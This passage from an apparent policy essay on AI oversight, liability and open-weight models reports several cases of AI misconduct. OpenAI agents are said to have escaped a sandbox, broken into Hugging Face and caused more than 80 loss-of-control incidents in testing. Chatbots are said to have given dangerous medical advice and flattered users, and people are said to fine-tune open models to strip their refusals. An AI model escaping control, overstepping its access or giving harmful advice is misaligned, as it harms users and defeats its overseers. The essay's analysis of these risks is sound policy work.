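An experiment with 2,784 people gives some realistic estimates of how often reviewers catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants spent about 50 seconds on each table. They caught 82% of typing errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

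The table below applies those rates to 10,000 decisions, 500 of which (5%) are wrong. The last row uses invented figures to show the effect of slower, more careful review. The final column assumes the agency can pay for only 139 hours of work, enough to spend 50 seconds on each case.

| Kind of review | Errors caught in checked cases | Hours to check every case | Errors left if all are checked | Errors left after 139 hours |
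|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds, typing errors | 82% | 139 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 seconds, wrong cell | 77% | 139 | 115 | 115 |
| 50 seconds, misapplied rules | 31% | 139 | 345 | 345 |
| 5 minutes, any error | 90% | 833 | 50 | 425 |

With a fixed budget, the careful reviewers leave the most errors uncorrected because they reach only a sixth of the cases. They would do much better if they could pick out the doubtful cases first. The third row is probably the best guide to benefit claims and insurance requests, where a mistake is more likely to be a misapplied rule than a swapped digit.

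The formula also leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. Reviewers who catch 77% of the 500 errors remove 385. If they also reverse 4% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 380, so the agency has paid for 139 hours of work for a net reduction of five errors. The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad, since paying for an unnecessary scan usually does less harm than refusing a necessary one.

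More accurate software makes it harder for human review to help. If the software gets only 1% of decisions wrong, the same reviewers catch 77 errors, so they reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly reverse fewer than 0.8% of the correct decisions.

### Making review work

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then examine the plan and decide whether to approve it.

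Such evidence needn't be very expensive. The agency could plant known errors among realistic cases and count how many its reviewers caught. It would need about 272 planted errors to measure a catch rate of around 77% to within five percentage points, by the same formula used for testing the sepsis alarm.

At a realistic error rate of 5%, that means about 5,440 cases, or 76 hours of work at 50 seconds each. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one person's mistakes tend to resemble each other. The low error rate matters because reviewers who hardly ever see a mistake may become less watchful. In the experiments on mammograms, diagnosis and emissions tables, participants who were given planted errors received them in 24% to 70% of cases.

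The AI Act says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", which a regulator might read as requiring a trial of this kind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check compliance. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers have heard of automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan would easily have met the second requirement.

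Another reply is to rely on the person affected, who has a stronger motive to find the mistake. Under SB 1120, a patient can file a grievance, and her doctor, who knows the case, can call whoever refused the scan. This works much better for a claimant wrongly accused of fraud, who knows that something has gone wrong, than for a patient whose sepsis alarm failed to go off, who has nothing to appeal. People who are ill or short of money may also give up, and a successful appeal can come too late.

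Staffing rules address time pressure on reviewers. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). SB 1120 gives insurers at most five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but it sets no minimum time for the doctor's review. A legislature could set a minimum or cap the number of cases per reviewer. More time alone may not be enough, however. In Beck's raw figures, slower participants were hardly more accurate, although they did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

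The design of the review task also matters. Some of Beck's participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer of its figures than the others did. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also replaced fewer correct figures with wrong ones. An agency that makes officials write a memo only when they disagree with the software therefore encourages them to agree. SB 1120 does roughly the reverse, by requiring a written explanation for a refusal and much less for an approval.

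Employers could also choose reviewers who are skeptical of AI. In the same experiment, skeptical reviewers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for accuracy made no real difference.

These measures can make review useful but also more expensive, and many agencies buy AI to save on staff. Green's test would at least show agencies, before they buy, whether the savings depend on giving reviewers too little time.

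### Keeping people able to intervene

Catastrophic-risk advocates also call for human oversight, but they usually mean that people should be able to monitor a highly capable system, and still be able to correct or stop it if it begins doing something nobody intended. The insurer's doctor, by contrast, checks only whether one refusal is right. The proposed red line against systems that people can't shut down and Amodei's proposed limit on AI that improves itself without human involvement both concern oversight of the system itself.

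Reviewing a system's decisions is separate from being able to shut it off. A doctor might check every decision of a program that only its seller can turn off, while a company might be able to halt an AI agent within seconds even though nobody reads most of what it does. Case-by-case review offers little protection against loss of control, because nobody could approve each step of an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. The automatic shut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor favor could offer more protection, so on this point they are closer to the catastrophic-risk advocates than their opposition to licensing would suggest.

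Overtrust is a problem for both kinds of oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired, finds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the same problem for people who have to judge an advanced system that is usually but not always correct.

One rule could serve both aims by making deployers prove that their staff can intervene. Article 14 already covers overruling a single output and stopping the whole system, and a legislature could require regular practice at both. A hospital would plant false alarms to test whether nurses notice them, then switch off the sepsis alarm for a shift and have staff check for sepsis themselves. A power company would stop the software that helps balance its grid and run the grid by hand.

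Practice of this kind would also maintain people's skills. Medical Economics reports that doctors who perform colonoscopies have already lost some proficiency after working with AI, and a stop button is of little use in a hospital if the staff can no longer do the work without AI.

Article 14 would need a wider scope to serve this purpose for catastrophic-risk advocates, because it applies to high-risk uses. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox was still unreleased and was not being used on patients or customers.

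## Liability for everyday errors and for disasters

When testing and human review both fail, a court may have to decide who pays for the damage. Reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates both want AI companies to face the risk of having to pay. How seriously a company takes that risk depends on what an injured person has to prove and whether the company could afford to lose the case.

### What an injured user has to prove

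Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which the advocacy group filed in San Francisco with other lawyers, gives the account of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor. According to the complaint, he started asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024, after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for years. He alleges that when he was having dizzy spells in the summer of 2025, the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, told him to rest in a recliner, move as little as possible and not regard his condition as serious until he had eight to ten more episodes.

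A couple of weeks later, he says, the chatbot told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". Hours after that, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots, according to the complaint.

To win a negligence claim, Winters must show that OpenAI owed him reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure caused his injury. Proving a lack of care is expensive because he needs internal documents and expert witnesses to show how OpenAI tested GPT-4o and what a careful company would have done. If OpenAI took every reasonable precaution and the chatbot still gave terrible advice, he loses.

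Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a company whose blasting showers you with rubble. But this rule covers only activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous however careful people are, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is not uncommon.

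Product liability is a better fit. Winters would have to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect injured him. California courts have two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, if the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A missing or inadequate warning can also make a product defective. Winters alleges that the chatbot advised him in October 2024 to consult a doctor, but gave such advice less often as the conversations got longer.

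Lawyers usually combine these theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, and makes each claim under both strict product liability and negligence.

| Theory | What Winters would have to prove, besides causation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care | Finding out what the company did and what it should have done |
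| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Running a chatbot is abnormally dangerous | Chatbots are in common use |
| Strict product liability | ChatGPT is a product, and its design or warnings were defective | Courts have often treated software as a service |

### Causation and the terms of use

All three theories require Winters to prove causation. OpenAI could argue that he had been ill for years, had already lost faith in doctors and might have stayed at home anyway. He also ignored relatives who urged him to get medical help, though he blames the chatbot for that too. In his favor, he has a record of the conversations and the opinions of the doctors who treated him.

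OpenAI has already used this defense in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents sued the company in 2025. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

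Causation is even harder to prove when an AI system makes a common harm slightly more common. Suppose a faulty sepsis alarm raises the number of deaths among 100 patients from 20 to 30. The alarm caused ten of the 30 deaths, but nobody can tell which ten. Each family can show only a one in three chance that the alarm made the difference, and civil cases usually require more than one in two. All 30 families could therefore lose. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but mostly in malpractice cases against doctors and hospitals.

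A company may also rely on its terms of use, which can warn users, cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration. OpenAI responded to the Winters case by saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. American courts generally don't let a seller use a contract to escape strict liability for physical injuries from a defective product, but a warning in the terms can reduce what the seller pays. In California, if a jury decided that Winters was 40% to blame for relying on the chatbot, he would collect 60% of his damages. Terms of use don't normally bind people who never agreed to them, such as the victim of a crime that a chatbot helped somebody plan.

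### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling on this question came in a case against Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company argued that product liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in part. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Futurism reported that she also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Google remained a defendant,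 partly on the theory that it had supplied a component, so the developer of an underlying model could be liable for a product that another company built on it.

The ruling has limited weight. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim, as The Dispatch explains. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested Conway's reasoning.

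Her distinction between design and ideas would also be hard to apply to Winters. A chatbot that flatters its users, or that drops its warnings in long conversations, has a design problem. The statement that a pain in the groin isn't dangerous looks more like an idea. But the chatbot's design produced that statement, and without the statement there might have been no injury. Reliability critics care a lot about where courts draw this line, because wrong answers are the main harm they expect from chatbots.

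Courts in California may soon have to draw that line. The National Law Review reports that in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, in which users or their families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the publication's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A similar federal case, over a murder and suicide, is going ahead separately. Judge Seeborg refused in April to halt it because he had "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve all its issues, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

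Claimants whose product liability argument fails can still argue negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### When a state sues

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured person to come forward. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints include the worries of both groups, citing dangerous medical advice and false claims of reliability as well as "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents.

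California's November 16 suit against OpenAI focuses on loss of control, particularly the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

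Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither requires him to show that OpenAI injured a particular user, so he avoids much of Winters's difficulty with causation. But he still has to persuade a judge that unsafe AI development can be a nuisance in the way a polluted river is.

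The penalties could be small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000. The total would be far higher if a court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which would probably matter more.

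The investigation has already produced information. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. One reason to value liability even when damages are low is that lawsuits and subpoenas can reveal facts a company would rather keep private.

### Statutes in Europe and a bill in Congress

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A person injured by a chatbot in Germany won't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows it is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. The company's terms of use can't exclude this liability.

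The directive's preamble states, however, that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could compare a chatbot's medical answer to that column. A claimant would reply that the answer is the output of defective software, so European courts may face the same problem as Judge Conway.

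The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. It offers no compensation to a qualified job applicant rejected by biased software. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped such people. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

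In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what a product does. It would also void contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A deployer, such as a hospital that buys a sepsis alarm, could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the hospital would face less risk of liability under the bill than the alarm's maker.

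### Who pays for misuse

Unlike the Winters case, which has only two parties, misuse cases also involve a criminal. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

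Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that nobody yet understands well how to allocate liability for misuse. If a model's safeguards could prevent all misuse, the developer would pay whenever the safeguards failed. But when a phishing email leads to fraud, the email provider and the victim's employer could also have helped prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor speak favorably of putting the duty on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Whoever hosts a model can review hundreds of messages from one account, which reveal much more about a user's intentions than a single question does. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore require hosts to monitor and report misuse. They don't think this would be enough. They accept that developers, who profit from good uses of AI, should morally bear some of the cost of bad ones, but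 they see no legal tool that would make developers do so.

### Damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

Catastrophic-risk advocates argue that a lawsuit after a disaster may be useless. If an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil argued in Noema that beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. A company worth $20 billion loses the same $20 billion whether it causes $50 billion or $10 trillion in damage.

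In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish or deter. Courts would award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of uninsurable harm. If a model escaped from a test and did $1 million of damage to a hospital's computers, the company would pay the $1 million plus a sum for the disaster that the same failure might have caused. Winters's injury would probably not lead to such an award, because bad medical advice is weak evidence of whether a model could escape human control.

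The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is

$10 trillion / 100,000 = $100 million

Suppose also that a warning case, small enough for the company to compensate the victims, occurs in one release out of 1,000. For the company to face the full $100 million on average, each warning case must carry

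$100 million × 1,000 = $100 billion

The next table shows the average cost per release for companies of different sizes, depending on whether they pay only for the catastrophe itself or only for warning cases.

| Most the company can pay | Average cost if it pays only after a catastrophe | Average cost if it pays $100 billion, or all it has, per warning case |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200,000 | $20 million |
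| $1 trillion | $10 million | $100 million |

A precaution that removed the whole risk for $50 million would be worth buying, since it would prevent $100 million of expected harm. Under ordinary liability, neither company has a financial reason to buy it. Weil's damages would give the larger company a reason, but not the smaller one, which would spend $50 million to save only $20 million.

The proposal would also require courts to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion or $1 trillion, depending on which estimate the court accepted. Current American law also strictly limits punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation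 would be constitutional. In the hospital example, the award would be 100,000 times the compensation. Legislators can't remove this limit by statute, because it comes from the Constitution.

A company could also prevent the warning cases without preventing the catastrophe. It might spend $1 million to fix the fault that lets models damage hospital computers, and avoid $100 million in expected damages, without fixing the tendency that made the model escape. Weil concedes this problem in a comment on the same essay and proposes setting damages according to how closely the smaller harm and the uninsurable risk are correlated, so that companies gain most from precautions that reduce both. But that requires another estimate that nobody yet knows how to make. There would also be no warning case to punish if the first serious failure were the catastrophe.

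### Insurance and rules before harm

Liability works best when harm is frequent and traceable, because companies can learn from earlier cases what a mistake costs, insurers can price the risk, and victims can identify whom to sue. Many chatbot injuries fit this description reasonably well, since the conversations leave a record. Catastrophes don't fit it, but their expected harm may be the largest, which is why Weil and others keep trying to adapt liability to them. California's SB 1047, for instance, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care.

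Compulsory insurance is one way to deal with companies that can't pay damages. At a Harvard College (2026) talk, Weil planned to outline a scheme that combined punitive damages and strict liability with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. In the illustration, the $20 billion company would need $100 billion of cover before release. A fair premium would be at least $100 million, so the company would pay for the whole risk in advance. It would also have a reason to take the $50 million precaution if its insurer lowered the premium in return.

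But insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate that premium, and $100 billion is about six times the roughly $16 billion that the American system for nuclear accidents provides. If insurers refused, the company couldn't release its model, and compulsory insurance would become a license that private insurers grant or withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that licensing protects the biggest companies would then apply to insurance too.

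The other answer is to require precautions before any harm occurs. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks the core problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, which liability addresses directly. A regulator has to know which precautions to demand, whereas a company facing the full cost of its risks can look for the cheapest ones itself.

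That advantage disappears if the company can't pay or doesn't believe the risk is real. An executive who thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero will not spend $50 million to prevent it, whatever a court might award afterwards. A testing rule would bind that executive anyway. It could also make lawsuits easier to win, because in many American courts breaking a safety law counts as evidence, or even proof, of negligence. If a statute listed the required tests and OpenAI had skipped one, Winters would not need to persuade a jury that a careful company would have run it.

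## Open-weight models

If a court ordered OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers medical questions, the change would reach every user, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Nobody could carry out such an order for an open-weight model, because its developer posts the weights (the numbers adjusted in training), and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and modify it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen.

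### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

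The developer also can't see what people ask a model that they run on their own computers. A company that hosts a model can notice an account that has spent a week asking about hospital networks and ban it. Filters that block dangerous requests are separate programs, so a user who runs the model privately can leave them out. Refusals trained into the model are a little harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable such safeguards.

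Fine-tuning is cheap. By the formula for training compute, further training of DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens would take

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws start to apply. Many regulatory instruments depend on the developer controlling its model, so they become much less effective once it no longer does.

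| Instrument | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Approval or a license for release | The regulator can refuse beforehand but has nothing useful to revoke afterwards |
| Emergency suspension | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| Compute threshold | It covers the original training run, while a stranger's modification takes very little compute |
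| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The result describes the version tested, which somebody may later unlock or improve |
| Monitoring of users | It works only where a company hosts the model |
| Liability | Victims can sue the developer, but may never identify the user or the people who modified the model |
| Use bans, domain validation and human review | They still bind a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer |

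The last row contains much of what reliability critics ask for.

### What everyone else gains

A hospital that builds its sepsis alarm on an open-weight model can keep patients' records on its own computers. The supplier also can't change or withdraw the model, a benefit that the UK's AI Security Institute stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* This partly solves the problem that updates cause for premarket approval. If the hospital validates the alarm in March, the same model will still be running in September unless the hospital replaces it.

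Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internals, and they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model that its owner has retired. But the weights alone don't show what data the model was trained on. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* objects that a company can withhold the training data and still call its model open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

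Openness may also weaken the biggest companies, since a start-up that can download a good model doesn't have to rent one. Meredith Whittaker, who cofounded the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West, who helps run it, have been skeptical of this. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they and David Widder argued that even very open AI depends on computing power and data that a few large companies control. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues cite that paper in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and largely accept the point. They expect open models to increase competition among companies that build products, but not among the suppliers of chips and computing power.

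### How much a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, wanted to replace arguments about whether open models are dangerous with a narrower question about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, search engines and older tools already make possible. They developed a six-step framework for assessing it and applied the framework to two kinds of misuse.

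| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of a real person without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to governments | Individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as celebrities |
| 2. Measure the risk without open models | Attackers have used automated tools for years and need to find only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping programs could already do it; one Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 images |
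| 3. List existing defenses | Several layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Online platforms can remove known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None that criminals had succeeded with an open model | Vast numbers of images and identifiable victims; a tuned model lets an amateur target one person |
| 5. Ask how easily new defenses could work | Fairly easily, because defenders can use the models on their own systems | With difficulty, because the software can run on a phone |
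| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access and spend money on it, and better models don't upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to that of existing technology, was low for software flaws and considerable for intimate images. The paper also applied its marginal-risk framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. This helps explain why the two sides had been arguing about different questions. A study might describe a threat in detail without asking what a criminal could already do, while a critic considered only what a criminal could already do.

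Later evidence supports the second conclusion. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

The framework has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI takes over, so it doesn't address what many catastrophic-risk advocates fear most.

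The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If regulators compare each release with the open models already available, every release may look harmless. If ten successive releases each multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.1, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6), although no single release added much. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day doesn't show how much harm can follow, because users may fine-tune the model later. It recommends the most intensive testing for any open model that exceeds the closed ones.

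### Hacking in 2026

The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model this way. The models have changed a great deal since. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. On 70 shorter tasks it matched closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the test, sometimes refused, so the testers asked again.

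*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into a working attack. On the full set of such tasks, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

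These tests measure what models can do, so they don't prove that open models have added much harm, though they do undermine the reasons for expecting little. AISI's simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and a real company might have noticed the intruder early on. Defenders still have better models than the public does, but only for a few months and only if a company like Anthropic gives them access. The analysis also assumed defenders would spend money that hospitals have mostly not had. And AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, the sort of change that could upset the balance. A regulator who wanted to rely on the 2024 finding would need to repeat the six steps.

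Open-weight models might help defenders, though how much is disputed. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The programmer who writes as antirez argues that restricting access is itself dangerous, because volunteers who maintain widely used software can't find their bugs unless a company admits them to a special program. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told The Next Web that the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

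### Three months or seven

How much a restriction could achieve depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a public closed model matched an open model's score on a general index. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally good models in private before they released them, so the true lag could be longer.

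Open-weight models have trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January on Epoch AI's general index. The gap in hacking looks somewhat wider. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. Barry reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis warned that open models could have today's hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats by January 2028, beyond any government's control, according to Axios' *DeepMind's AI watchdog plan* (2026). The hacking abilities may arrive sooner. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, and a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November of that year. However, AISI cautioned that open developers might not match so large a jump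 on the usual schedule.

### The case for holding weights back

A developer cannot undo the mistaken release of an open model, but it can still publish a model it mistakenly withheld, with the benefits delayed by some months. This asymmetry is probably the best argument for checking open models more strictly than closed ones, and it would apply even if most releases were harmless.

In its 2023 letter on licensing, the Future of Life Institute demanded proof of safety before deployment. It didn't mention open weights, but an open-weight model could hardly meet this demand, because the developer would in effect have to vouch for versions that other people had yet to make. The institute gave the example of AI for drug discovery, which people could repurpose to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. It also called for binding international agreements, because harm from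 AI crosses borders.

The main problem with a purely American restriction is that developers elsewhere could still release open models. If Congress had banned open releases this autumn, Amazon could not have published Ergo on December 1, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had already been available from China for nearly four weeks. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. The White House's voluntary review reportedly excludes open models, so it covers only models whose developers can still correct them. Hassabis would include open and foreign models in his tests, but a failed test could only keep a Chinese model off the American market, and an attacker could get it elsewhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints, because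 developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

An agreement with China would change this. Xi Jinping called in July for openness and sharing in AI, and many people took that as a promise of further releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech, and he thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that the Chinese government is watching the models closely and would act if it measured a serious risk. If so, China's own tests might lead it to restrict releases sooner than American pressure would.

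Not all catastrophic-risk advocates want to ban open-weight models now. Scott Alexander, who takes the possibility of an AI takeover seriously, calls himself neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open releases can continue forever, but he expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone if an open model was dangerous. That reasoning depends on the closed models being aligned, which he says nobody knows how to do yet.

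### Who would apply for approval?

The reliability critics disagree more sharply about open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept open weights fairly easily because they think safety depends mostly on how people use a model. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. They do count monitoring by the host as a notable advantage of closed models.

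Critics who want approval before release have to say who would apply for it. Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot builds it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot has published. If the law requires approval only for finished products, as the AI Now Institute would prefer, the chatbot's maker applies and runs the trials, so the published weights cause little difficulty.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the underlying model also need approval. Moonshot would have much less reason to cooperate with that than a drug company does, because it has already given its model away. A regulator could instead require an application from any company that hosts the model for American customers. That would cover most people, because few own hardware that can run a model this large. Someone running a smaller model on a laptop would still be outside the rule, and no company is responsible for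 what that person does with it.

Marcus has changed his position on open-weight models. When Meta was promoting its open Llama models, he called it "terrifying" in *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk* that a single company could decide on humanity's behalf to release models openly. By the summer of 2026, he thought it was too late to stop open models. In *China has all but caught up*, he responded to the idea of outlawing open source with "Good luck with that", since the models would survive on the dark web and in other countries. He also opposes a ban on Chinese models because it would raise prices and stifle innovation.

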